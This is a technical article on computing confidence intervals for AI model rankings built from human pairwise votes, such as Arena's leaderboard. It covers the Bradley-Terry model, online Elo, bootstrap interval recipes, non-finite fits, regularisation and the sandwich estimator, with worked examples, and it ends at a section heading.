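# Bootstrapped confidence intervals for model rankings built from human pairwise preferences

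## From votes to scores: the Bradley-Terry model and what an interval claims

A ranking built from human pairwise preferences orders AI models by how often people prefer their answers to other models' answers. People see two answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into one score per AI model. The votes are a sample of those that people might cast, so the scores and ranks contain error, and a confidence interval gives a range for each. One way to compute such an interval is the bootstrap, which draws many new datasets from the observed votes with replacement, refits the scores to each, and measures how much the scores vary.

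### Where the votes come from

The best-known source of votes is Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS launched as Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to Arena's *How It Works*. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper by the platform's team, describes two further buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", for visitors who cannot choose. The site supplies no prompts, so the votes reflect what its visitors ask.

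By January 2024 the platform had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people on more than 50 models. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Those models form 90,951 pairs, so each pair would have only about 100 votes if the votes were spread evenly.

Votes are spread very unevenly across models. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that in the first week the organisers matched models they expected to be close in strength, then switched to random pairing, then added a ninth model near the end. Chiang and colleagues later steered votes towards pairs of similar strength, where the outcome was most uncertain. New models also keep arriving. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records five additions to the text leaderboard on 25 September. On Arena's leaderboard, a model from the research institute Ai2 has 819 votes and a score of 1321, plus or minus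 21 points. An Anthropic model one point above it has 194,909 votes and a margin of 3 points.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Zermelo (1929) addressed the same problem for chess in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, which rates players from tournament results. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo was mainly concerned with tournaments in which some pairs of players meet more often than others, and he tried his method on the New York masters' tournament of 1924. (Glickman dates the paper to 1928.) Little work on the problem followed for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in 1952, perhaps without knowing of Zermelo's work, and it is now named after them. The Elo system for rating chess players is also based on it.

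Give each AI model $i$ a number $\theta_i$, its Bradley-Terry score. The probability that model $i$ wins a vote against model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Under this formula, the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is $\theta_i-\theta_j$. These differences add along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A must beat C at 9 to 4, a probability of 0.692. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1955 derived the whole formula from the requirement that odds multiply in this way. This requirement is strong because it means that the votes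 between A and B, and between B and C, determine what to expect of A against C.

To estimate the scores from votes, one looks for the values that make the observed votes most probable. Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$. If the votes are independent, the log-likelihood, which Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, states in an equivalent form, is

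$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\left[\theta_i - \ln\left(e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}\right)\right].$$

Setting the derivatives of the log-likelihood to zero gives one equation per model, which requires the number of votes the model won to equal the number expected under the fitted scores, given the opponents it faced. A model's score therefore depends on its opponents as well as its win total. For the same number of votes, a thousand wins against strong opponents give a higher score than a thousand wins against weak ones.

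The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression. Each vote is a row of data, with $+1$ in the column of one model, $-1$ in the column of its opponent and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the model marked $+1$ won and 0 if it lost. When a logistic regression without an intercept is fitted to these rows, its coefficients are the Bradley-Terry scores. Ordinary software can do the fitting, and the standard theory of errors for regression coefficients applies. Arena cites quick computation and the ease of adding further terms among its reasons for choosing the model.

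The method of counting tied votes can distort the intervals without changing the scores. Zermelo suggested in a footnote counting every win and loss twice, and every draw as one win plus one loss. Glickman warns that this doubles the apparent sample size. The standard errors, which measure the typical size of the sampling error, are then too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Counting a tied vote as half a win for each side gives the same scores without changing the number of votes.

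### A worked example

Take three models, A, B and C, with 1,000 votes for each pair and no tied votes.

| Pair | Wins for the first model | Wins for the second model | Log-odds from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 600 | 400 | 0.405 |
| B against C | 600 | 400 | 0.405 |
| A against C | 692 | 308 | 0.809 |

A won 1,292 votes in all, B won 1,000 and C won 708. B won exactly half of its 2,000 votes, and the equation for B holds only if A stands as far above B as B stands above C. Call that step $d$. The equation for A is then

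$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}} = 1.292,$$

and its solution is $d \approx 0.405$. The three pairs agree almost perfectly here, because 692 is the whole number nearest to the 692.3 wins that odds of 9 to 4 imply. Real votes are seldom so obliging.

Leaderboards usually convert log-odds to the Elo scale familiar from chess by multiplying by $400/\ln 10$, about 173.7, and adding a constant. On this scale, a difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses the same conversion for Arena's data. In the example, each step of 0.405 becomes about 70 points, and A leads C by about 141. If B is at 1000, A is at about 1070 and C at about 930.

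### What the votes can and cannot fix

B's score of 1000 is arbitrary, because the formula contains only differences between scores. Adding 50 points to all three models changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the likelihood. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the two usual remedies, which are to hold one model at a fixed value or to require the scores to sum to zero, which fixes their mean. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero. TTS Arena, a speech synthesis leaderboard, centres its scores around 1500, according to its *Ranking* documentation. A score of 1500 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with a score of 1500 on another.

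The votes may not determine even the differences between scores. If nobody had compared C with A or B, the votes would fix the gap between A and B but not C's position relative to them. Every model must therefore be linked to every other by some chain of comparisons, but the link need not be direct. If we deleted only the 1,000 votes between A and C, the fit would still put A 141 points above C, because both were compared with B.

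A connected graph of comparisons is necessary but not sufficient. If A had won all 2,000 of its votes, raising its score would always make the data more probable, so no finite score would be best. The exact condition, which goes back to Lester Ford in 1957, is that however the models are split into two groups, some model in each group has beaten some model in the other at least once. As Hunter argues, if one group wins every vote against the other, doubling the strengths $e^{\theta_i}$ of the winning group always raises the likelihood. In the example, a single win for C over A would be enough to satisfy the condition. Even with millions of votes in total, a new model with few votes can come close to breaking it, and a resampled dataset can break it where the original did not. Fang and colleagues mention two solutions, a penalty on extreme scores and a Bayesian prior, both of which yield finite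 scores whatever the votes.

### The true value behind an interval

A confidence interval is meant to contain a true value, so the true scores have to be defined. If the Bradley-Terry formula described people's preferences exactly, the true scores would be the $\theta_i$ that generate the votes. The formula is probably never exact, and preferences can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Chiang and colleagues therefore use a definition that makes sense whether or not the formula is right. They define the true scores as those that fit best, on average, over the whole population of votes, with every pair of models equally frequent.

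Equal frequency matters because, when the formula does not hold, the scores depend on how often each pair is compared. If people had split evenly between A and C, 500 to 500, while the other two pairs stayed at 600 to 400, no three scores could reproduce the results, and the best compromise would put A 23 points above B. Cutting the votes between A and C from 1,000 to 100, with the same percentages, would raise that lead to 59 points without changing any vote between A and B. To keep the pairing schedule from affecting the scores, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing its pair, which brings the lead back to 23. LMArena, as Arena was called for a time, also built a reweighting for models with fewer votes into Arena-Rank, its open-source ranking package. When the formula does hold, the weights do not change the true scores and affect only the precision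 of the estimates.

### Sampling uncertainty, confidence intervals and coverage

These intervals measure sampling uncertainty. Even if the population of voters, the prompts they tend to bring, the pairing rule and the AI models themselves stay fixed, chance still decides which votes arrive. If the true probability that A beats B is 0.6, A would win between about 570 and 630 of another 1,000 independent votes in 95% of cases. Using this pair alone, those win counts convert to score differences of 49 to 92 points, compared with a true gap of 70. The votes against C narrow the range somewhat.

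That the votes are independent is an assumption, and public data may not be enough to check it. The Arena records used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* do not identify voters, and one person may have cast many of the votes.

A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure designed to produce intervals that contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. Each repetition is a whole new study, with new votes from the same population, a new fit and a new interval. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true value, and it can differ from the stated share. For example, a procedure with a nominal 95% might have a coverage of 88% because its formula ignores something or because the sample is too small for the approximation behind it. Coverage can't be calculated from a leaderboard because the true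 scores are unknown, so researchers usually estimate it by simulation. They choose the scores, generate votes from them many times, and count how often the intervals contain those scores.

The percentage belongs to the procedure. Any one interval on a leaderboard either contains the true score or misses it, and with 427 models and a coverage of exactly 95% for each, one should expect about 21 misses. Chiang and colleagues ask for more when they turn scores into ranks. They want a region $\mathcal{C}$ that contains the true scores $s$ of all the models at once:

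$$P(s \in \mathcal{C}) \geq 1-\alpha,$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$ for 95%. Intervals that meet this joint condition, called simultaneous intervals, have to be wider than intervals that each meet the 95% separately.

### A score, a comparison or a rank

Readers bring at least three different questions to a leaderboard, and one column of margins does not answer them all.

The precision of a model's score depends on where the scale has its fixed point. If we fix model B's score at 1000, its interval has no width, and the interval for model A describes the gap between A and B. If we fix the mean score instead, each interval describes a model's distance from the average of the field. Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to fix the mean because it minimises the variance of the estimates. But no choice of fixed point adds information about how two models compare.

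Whether A is better than B is a question about the difference $\theta_A-\theta_B$, from which the fixed point drops out. The difference needs its own interval, and checking whether the two score intervals overlap is a poor substitute. On Arena's leaderboard a Google model stands at 1522, give or take 5, and a Meta model at 1511, give or take 6. The intervals touch at 1517. If the two errors were independent, though, the margin for the difference would be $\sqrt{5^2+6^2}$, about 8 points, and a gap of 11 would be enough to put the Google model ahead. (Two scores from one fit are not quite independent, so the exact margin also requires their covariance.)

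The ranks A could hold depend on every other model in the list. Chiang and colleagues define a model's true rank as one plus the number of models with higher true scores. In the worked example, claiming first place for A requires confidence that its true score is higher than both B's and C's. When many models have similar scores, a small error in one score can move that model past dozens of others. LMArena therefore now publishes a rank spread, a range of ranks, beside each score and its interval. The leader of the text leaderboard has a margin of 10 points and a rank spread from 1 to 3. The model in 24th place, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the same margin but a rank spread from 9 to 50.

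## 2023: from shuffled Elo ratings to resampled votes

Chiang and colleagues published the first Arena leaderboard in May 2023. It rated nine models, without confidence intervals, using about 4,700 votes from the site's first week. Two open chatbots, Koala and a model from the OpenAssistant project, came second and third with ratings of 1082 and 1065, and readers could not tell whether chance could explain the 17-point gap. The ratings came from the online Elo algorithm, which processes votes one at a time and updates both models' ratings after each. By December the team had dropped this algorithm, partly because it had made their first confidence intervals too wide.

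### Online Elo and the order of the votes

Online Elo gives every model the same starting rating, say 1000. When models A and B meet with current ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the algorithm computes the score it expects A to get,

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

and then corrects A's rating by a multiple of the surprise:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A).$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and ½ if the vote was a tie. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant $K$ limits how far a single vote can move a rating. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual chess values as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, whose strength changes faster.

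The order of the votes affects the final ratings because each update uses an expected score calculated from the current ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, $K$ is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B drops to 984. A is now the favourite, with an expected score of 0.546, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second vote, more than the 16 it gained. A ends at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings swap. The latest winner finishes ahead in both cases, even though each model has one win. Order also matters in long records. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, a blog tutorial, reproduces a demonstration by the Arena team in which processing the votes in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

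*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) explains this through the link between Elo and the Bradley-Terry model. For a single vote, the derivative of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with respect to A's score is $S_A-E_A$. Each Elo update is therefore a step of stochastic gradient ascent, which moves the scores slightly in the direction that makes that vote more likely. A maximum-likelihood fit finds the scores at which these derivatives sum to zero over all the votes. Online Elo ratings get close to those scores but keep moving, because every new vote changes two ratings.

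Two approximations that Szczecinski uses show what $K$ controls. Write $s$ for 173.7, the factor that converts log-odds to Elo points. The influence of a model's starting rating fades as $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $t$ counts the votes the model has taken part in and

$$\tau = \frac{4s}{K}.$$

Once that influence has gone, the rating keeps fluctuating with a variance of about $sK/2$. With $K=4$, the value Arena used, $\tau$ is about 174 votes and the standard deviation is about 18.6 points. This variance does not depend on the number of votes, so a model with 15,000 votes has as noisy a rating as one with 1,000. Szczecinski checked the formula by simulating tournaments among 30 players. The formula predicted variances of 1740 for an average $K$ of 20 and 5220 for a $K$ of 60, and the simulations gave about 1762 and 5807.

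Choosing a smaller $K$ only partly solves the problem. Dividing $K$ by four halves the noise, but a new model then needs four times as many votes to reach its proper place. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) also finds that the error grows with the square root of $K$ when $K$ is small, and its simulations indicate that the ratings are biased estimates of the true strengths.

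If the errors in two models' ratings are independent, the standard deviation of the gap between the ratings is about $\sqrt{Ks}$, or 26 points at $K=4$. Szczecinski suggests this as the smallest gap that should count as evidence, and at that gap the higher-rated player is truly better with a probability of only 84%. The 17-point gap between second and third place at the launch would be below this threshold.

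### A thousand orders of the same votes

Chiang and colleagues first tried to find a $K$ that kept the ratings steady but still let new models' ratings rise. They settled instead on running online Elo over 1,000 permutations of the votes and taking a central value for each model, which gave stable scores.

Boubdir and colleagues tested this remedy on simulated votes. They generated 1,000 games between two models, with one model's probability of winning set at 0.51, 0.55 or 0.6, and reran online Elo on up to 10,000 random orders of the same outcomes, starting both models at 1400 each time. At 0.6, the ratings from a single order were already stable. Near 0.5, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single order could put the weaker model ahead, particularly with a large $K$. Averages over 100 or more orders were stable, but *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) found that the ranks of two models could still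 change after as many as 1,000 permutations.

Chiang and colleagues used the same 1,000 runs to compute the confidence intervals. They later wrote that these intervals were too wide and were in effect intervals for the original online ratings. The published score was a central value of the 1,000 runs, so most of the noise from the order of the votes had cancelled out. The interval, however, showed the spread of single runs, each still fully affected by that noise.

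In the worked example of models A, B and C, with 1,000 votes per pair, 95% of single online Elo runs at $K=4$ would put the gap between A and B within about 52 points of its average ($1.96\sqrt{Ks}$). A Bradley-Terry fit to the same 3,000 votes has a margin of about 18 points. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes, a single Elo run on all 3,000 votes is about as precise as a Bradley-Terry fit to 370.

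Those intervals also didn't show that ratings were less certain for new models than for well-tested ones. In December 2023 a Perplexity model had 1,041 votes and a version of GPT-3.5 had 15,974. Other things being equal, sampling error should make the first model's interval about four times as wide as the second's. The noise in online Elo depends on $K$, so it would give both intervals about the same width.

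Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of runs, to get the standard error of their average, would be wrong in the other direction. The standard error measures how precisely the runs determine the average over orders, and more shuffling can make it arbitrarily small without any new votes. Boubdir and colleagues ran a simulation in which A was slightly ahead of B, and B was far ahead of a third model. Averaged over 100 orders with $K=1$, B was rated 1454 and A 1434, with standard errors of about half a point. With $K=16$ the averages were in the right order, 1460 for A and 1453 for B. The likely reason is that $\tau$ is about 700 votes at $K=1$, so the ratings had not moved far enough from their common start, an error that the standard errors do not measure.

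### Resampling the votes and refitting

In December 2023, when Arena had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, Chiang and colleagues replaced online Elo with the Bradley-Terry model. Chess needs an online algorithm because players improve or decline and games take place all over the world, but Arena had all its votes in one place and most of its models did not change. Because the new method assumes that models stay fixed, the team began to rate dated versions of commercial models separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, though the team noted that a change in the site's users or in the opponents could also explain the gap.

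A Bradley-Terry fit gives the same scores whatever the order of the votes, so resampling it measures sampling error alone. For a dataset of $N$ votes, the bootstrap runs as follows:

1. Draw $N$ votes at random, with replacement, from the $N$ observed votes. Some enter the new dataset twice or more, and about 37% do not enter it.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the new dataset by maximum likelihood.
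3. Shift all the scores so that the reference, either one chosen model or the mean of all models, has its fixed value.
4. Store the full set of scores. Together with the resampled votes, they form one replicate.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are $B$ replicates.
6. For each score or difference of interest, read an interval off its $B$ stored values.

Step 1 uses the observed votes as the best available estimate of the population of votes. Since one cannot rerun the website a thousand times to see how much the scores would vary, one draws a thousand samples from the observed votes instead. The spread of the replicates around the original fit then serves as an estimate of the spread of the original fit around the truth.

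Chiang and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking, but the Bradley-Terry intervals were generally narrower. They also reflected the number of votes, so newly added models with few votes had wider intervals than the other models. The code in the blog tutorial sets $B$ to 100, as does *SciArena* (2025), a platform that applies the same procedure to answers about the scientific literature.

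Tied votes count as half a win and half a loss. Arena's code does this with whole numbers by counting every win twice and every tied vote as one win for each side. As with Zermelo's similar suggestion, this doubling makes standard errors from the usual formula too small. The bootstrap avoids this problem if the doubling comes after the draw, because the replicate still contains $N$ independently drawn votes. Doubling the data first and then drawing $2N$ rows would make the standard errors too small again.

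In the worked example, $N$ is 3,000. One replicate might contain 1,010 votes between A and B (594 won by A), 985 between B and C (601 won by B), and 1,005 between A and C (702 won by A). The fit to these votes puts A 64 points above B and B 80 points above C, compared with 70 each in the original fit. Over many replicates, the standard deviation of the gap between A and B approaches 9.2 points. The middle 95% of the gaps run from about 52 to 88, which gives a confidence interval of 70 plus or minus 18.

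The votes against C help narrow the margin to 18 points. With only the 1,000 votes between A and B, it would be 22 points. Halving the 18-point margin would require four times as many votes for every pair.

### Three ways to read off the interval

Step 6 can be done in several ways. Here $\hat\delta$ is the original estimate of a difference, $\delta^*_1,\dots,\delta^*_B$ are its values in the replicates, and $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those values.

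The percentile interval takes these two points as they are:

$$[\,q_{0.025},\; q_{0.975}\,].$$

The pivot interval, also known as the basic or reverse percentile interval, reflects them around the estimate:

$$[\,2\hat\delta - q_{0.975},\; 2\hat\delta - q_{0.025}\,].$$

The normal interval uses only the standard deviation $s^*$ of the replicates:

$$\hat\delta \pm 1.96\,s^*, \qquad s^* = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\delta^*_b-\bar\delta^*\right)^2}.$$

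In the worked example, the replicates are nearly normally distributed around 70, so all three recipes give 52 to 88. The recipes give different intervals when the replicates are off-centre or lopsided.

If the replicates tend to lie 5 points above the original estimate, the original estimate probably lies about 5 points above the truth, so the pivot interval moves down. The percentile interval moves up instead. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, works through an estimate with an upward bias of 0.2 standard errors. The correct 90% interval extends from 1.84 standard errors below the estimate to 1.44 above it, and the percentile interval reverses these two distances.

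The conclusion reverses for skewed distributions, where the percentile interval is more accurate than the pivot interval. When a distribution has a long right tail, the error of an estimate depends on the size of the true value, and a correct interval has to extend further towards the tail. The percentile interval does so to some extent, while the pivot interval extends further the other way. Hesterberg compared how large a sample each method needs, when averaging strongly skewed exponential data, before its error rate on either side comes within 10% of the intended rate. The percentile interval needed about 2,400 observations, an interval built on the bootstrap standard deviation about 5,100, and the pivot interval more than 8,000. His advice on the pivot interval is "don't use it in practice".

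Chiang and colleagues nevertheless named the pivot bootstrap as one of two methods in their 2024 paper, then chose a closed-form alternative. They cited DiCiccio and Efron's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (1996), which surveys more refined methods designed to be an order of magnitude more accurate than the normal interval. The choice of method hardly matters for models with thousands of votes and a win rate well away from 0 and 100%, since wins and losses are far less skewed than Hesterberg's exponential data.

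When $B$ is small, the normal interval has a practical advantage. With 100 replicates, the lower endpoint of a percentile interval depends on the two or three lowest values. In the worked example, random variation from resampling alone would move each endpoint of that interval by about 2.5 points, and the margin of a normal interval by about 1.3 points. With 1,000 replicates, both figures fall below one point.

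### What the choice of reference does

Step 3 looks like a formality, but it decides how wide each model's own interval is. These are the 95% margins for the worked example under three choices of reference:

| Reference | A | B | C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fixed at 1000 | 1070 ± 18 | 1000 ± 0 | 930 ± 18 | 70 ± 18 |
| C fixed at 930 | 1070 ± 19 | 1000 ± 18 | 930 ± 0 | 70 ± 18 |
| Mean fixed at 1000 | 1070 ± 11 | 1000 ± 10 | 930 ± 11 | 70 ± 18 |

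Every row uses the same votes and fits, and only the split of the uncertainty between the models changes. The last column stays the same because step 3 shifts A and B by the same amount within each replicate, which cancels in their difference.

The table also shows why the last column can't be recovered from the others. Treating the errors of A and B as independent gives a margin of 26 points with C as the reference and 15 with the mean, but the correct margin is 18. With C as the reference, both scores include the same error from C's results, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With the mean as the reference, A's score can only rise above the mean if others fall below it, so the errors of A and B tend to go in opposite directions. The safe procedure is to subtract the two scores within each replicate and read the interval off the $B$ differences, which requires keeping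 the full set of scores from step 4.

If the reference model has few votes, every other model's interval is wide. Suppose a fourth model, D, has only 20 votes, all against B, and has won 16 of them. With D's rating fixed, A, B and C would each have a margin of roughly 190 points, and a reader might conclude that the three were indistinguishable, even though A's lead over B would still be 70 plus or minus 18. Arena at one time fixed the rating of a Meta model, llama-13b, at 800, so that model had no interval of its own.

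Fixing the mean avoids the dependence on one model. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiHTMLBench*, who rank AI models by how faithfully they turn document pages into web pages, centre their Bradley-Terry scores and resample whole pages instead of single comparisons. Their leading model has a score of 155 and an interval from 141 to 169. Among their top nine models, the distances from the score to the two ends of the interval differ by little more than a point, so the three recipes would nearly agree there too. (AI judges calibrated on human votes made most of the 10,000 comparisons.)

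### Replicates without a finite fit

Model D, with 16 wins and 4 losses, shows what goes wrong in small studies. Because D has met only B, the fit sets the gap between them to the log-odds of D's record, $\ln(16/4)$, which is 241 Elo points. A replicate may contain fewer than four losses for D, or none. If there are none, D has no finite best score, as explained earlier for a model that wins all its votes.

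This happens more often than one might think. In a large dataset, the chance that a replicate contains none of a given set of $m$ votes is

$$\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^N \approx e^{-m}.$$

For D's four losses this is 1.8%, so the chance that at least one of 100 replicates fails is about 84%. A model with a single loss has no finite score in 37% of replicates. Tied votes reduce this risk, since each supplies half a loss and counts towards $m$.

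The three recipes now give different results. The normal interval cannot be computed, because values that include infinity have no standard deviation. The percentile interval can still be computed, because only 1.8% of the scores are infinite and they fall within the top 2.5% that the interval cuts off. It runs from about 70 to 530 points. The pivot interval, which reflects the percentile interval around the original estimate, runs from about −50 to 410. D is therefore clearly better than B on the percentile interval but may be worse on the pivot interval. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a win rate between 56% and 94%, or 44 to 487 points, which supports the percentile interval here. With three losses instead of four, 5% of the scores would be infinite and the percentile interval would have no upper limit.

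A replicate can also split into groups of models that no vote connects. If only three votes linked two sets of models, about 5% of replicates would contain none of those votes, and in those replicates the position of one set relative to the other would be arbitrary. Having so few linking votes is unlikely in an established leaderboard but quite possible in a study with a few hundred votes and many models.

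Software seldom reports either failure clearly. When an estimate is infinite, the optimiser stops at its iteration limit or tolerance and returns a large finite number. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, recommend checking for both failures before fitting. In their check, each vote is an arrow from the winner to the loser, and one model can reach another if a path of arrows leads to it. If two models can each reach the other, the gap between their ratings is finite. If only one can reach the other, the fitted probability that it wins is 1. If neither can, the data do not determine the probability. A program can run this check on every replicate.

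Discarding the failed replicates would be wrong because it would remove exactly those in which D did best, and so lower the upper end of D's interval.

The usual remedy is to add a small penalty on extreme scores. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, compares three versions. The ridge penalty replaces the log-likelihood $\ell(\theta)$ with

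$$\ell(\theta) - \lambda\sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pulls the scores more strongly towards zero. The second version adds a fraction $\delta$ of a win and $\delta$ of a loss to each side of every pair of models. The third adds a phantom player with a fixed score of zero and gives every model a win and a loss against it, each with weight $\rho$. The phantom player also fixes the scale, so no other reference is necessary. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) arrives at much the same device from a Bayesian prior, which amounts to one fictitious win and one fictitious loss per player.

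For scores near zero, Glickman shows that the added pairs act like a ridge penalty with $\lambda\approx\delta J/4$, where $J$ is the number of models, and the phantom player like one with $\lambda\approx\rho/4$. The factor $J$ matters on a large leaderboard. With 427 models and $\delta=1$, the added pairs would give every model 852 artificial results, more than the 819 real votes of the Ai2 model on Arena, while the phantom player would add two. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes a variant that adds a small amount only to the results of pairs that have met. The fit is then finite and unique exactly when the comparison graph is connected, so the variant can handle an undefeated model but not a bootstrap replicate whose graph is disconnected.

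All these penalties introduce bias because they pull the scores together, whereas fixing only the mean does not, as *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) points out. Adding one win and one loss to each pair that has met lowers the gap between D and B from 241 points to 213. The gap between A and B, which is based on far more votes, changes by less than 0.2 points. With very few votes, the penalty can almost entirely determine the estimate. Glickman gives the example of a player who has won five games out of five. The estimated lead is 417 Elo points with $\delta=½$ and 1,076 with $\delta=1/98$. He derives the second value by requiring a single win to imply a 99% chance of winning again.

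The replicates do not reliably show how large this bias is. Hesterberg lists regularised regression among the methods for which the bootstrap can misjudge bias, because the estimate depends on the amount of data as well as on the proportions in it. An interval for a strong newcomer may therefore be too low, even if the spread of the replicates gives no sign of it.

Analysts can choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the votes and keeping the value that best predicts the rest. Glickman recommends repeating this choice in every replicate, because an interval computed with a fixed penalty leaves out the uncertainty about the penalty's strength. Repeating it multiplies the number of fits. The logistic regression routine in scikit-learn, the Python library that Arena's code uses, applies a ridge penalty by default, but the version of the code in the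 blog tutorial turns it off.

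## 2024: a formula in place of resampling

The bootstrap estimates variance by refitting the Bradley-Terry model to a hundred resampled datasets, which is slow. The sandwich estimator gives the variance directly from one formula. In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues compared the two methods and wrote that they had chosen to deploy the sandwich estimator, but Arena's public leaderboard kept showing bootstrap intervals until July 2025.

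### The sandwich variance

Write $x_t$ for the data row of vote $t$, with $+1$ for one model, $-1$ for its opponent and no column for the reference model, whose score does not vary. Let $y_t$ be the outcome, $p_t$ the fitted probability that the model marked $+1$ wins, and $\omega_t$ the weight of the vote, which is 1 in an ordinary fit. The derivative of the vote's log-likelihood with respect to the scores, its gradient, is

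$$g_t = \omega_t\,(y_t-p_t)\,x_t.$$

At the fitted scores $\hat\theta$ these gradients sum to zero. At the true scores, $\theta^\circ$, they usually do not, because chance has given some models a few wins too many. Near its peak the log-likelihood is almost a parabola, so the error in the scores is roughly proportional to that surplus:

$$\hat\theta-\theta^\circ \approx H^{-1}\sum_t g_t(\theta^\circ), \qquad H=\sum_t \omega_t\,p_t(1-p_t)\,x_t x_t^\top.$$

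$H$ is the Hessian of the log-likelihood, its matrix of second derivatives, with the sign reversed. If the votes are independent, the variances of their gradients add up, and the product of each gradient with itself estimates its variance. The covariance matrix of the scores is therefore approximately

$$V = H^{-1}\,G\,H^{-1}, \qquad G=\sum_t g_t g_t^\top.$$

The formula is called a sandwich because $G$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. $G$ uses the actual residuals $y_t-p_t$ to measure how much the sum of the gradients would vary from one set of votes to another. $H$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. The more sharply it curves, the less a surplus of wins moves the scores. $H^{-1}$ appears twice because a variance is a squared quantity.

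### The bootstrap as one Newton step

The bootstrap and the sandwich look unrelated, but they estimate the same thing. Newton's method, a standard way to fit such models, improves a set of scores by adding $H^{-1}$ times the current sum of gradients. Start at the original fit $\hat\theta$ and take one such step towards the best fit for a bootstrap replicate. If vote $t$ appears $k_t$ times in the replicate, the step is

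$$H^{-1}\sum_t k_t\,g_t.$$

Drawing $N$ votes with replacement gives each count $k_t$ a mean of 1 and a variance of $1-1/N$, and gives each pair of counts a covariance of $-1/N$. The covariance of the summed gradients is then

$$\sum_t g_t g_t^\top-\frac1N\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)^{\!\top}=G,$$

since the gradients sum to zero at $\hat\theta$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ on both sides gives $V$ exactly. Infinitely many one-step replicates would therefore reproduce the sandwich variance, and the only thing that drawing them at random adds is noise.

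A full refit takes further steps and recomputes $H$ for each replicate. These corrections are tiny when each model has thousands of votes, but not when it has only a few. Model D from the previous section won 16 of its 20 votes, all against B, which put it 241 Elo points ahead. In a replicate where D wins all 20, a full refit gives it an infinite score, whereas a single Newton step puts it 458 points ahead. The sandwich interval runs from 50 to 431 points. Because it is always symmetric, it doesn't show that the upper end is much less certain than the lower.

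### The worked example again

Models A, B and C have 1,000 votes for each pair. A vote with a fitted probability of 0.6 adds $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ to the curvature, so the votes between A and B contribute 240, those between B and C another 240, and those between A and C about 213. With C as the reference, and A and B in that order,

$$H\approx\begin{pmatrix}453&-240\\-240&480\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.00300&0.00150\\0.00150&0.00283\end{pmatrix}.$$

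The filling comes out the same as $H$. For the votes between A and B, for example, the squared residuals add up to $600\times0.4^2+400\times0.6^2=240$. The sandwich therefore reduces to $H^{-1}$, and the variance of A minus B is

$$0.00300+0.00283-2\times0.00150=0.00283.$$

The standard error is the square root, 0.053 in log-odds or 9.2 Elo points, the value that the bootstrap approaches over many replicates.

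The 1,000 votes between A and B alone would give a standard error of $1/\sqrt{240}$, or 0.065 (11.2 points). The other 2,000 votes help because they link A to B through C. Information along a chain combines like electrical conductors in series, so the two links of 213 and 240 together provide $1/(1/213+1/240)$, or about 113. Adding this to the direct 240 gives 353, and $1/\sqrt{353}$ is 0.053 again. The votes involving C therefore add as much information as about 470 extra votes between A and B.

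### When the plain inverse Hessian is wrong

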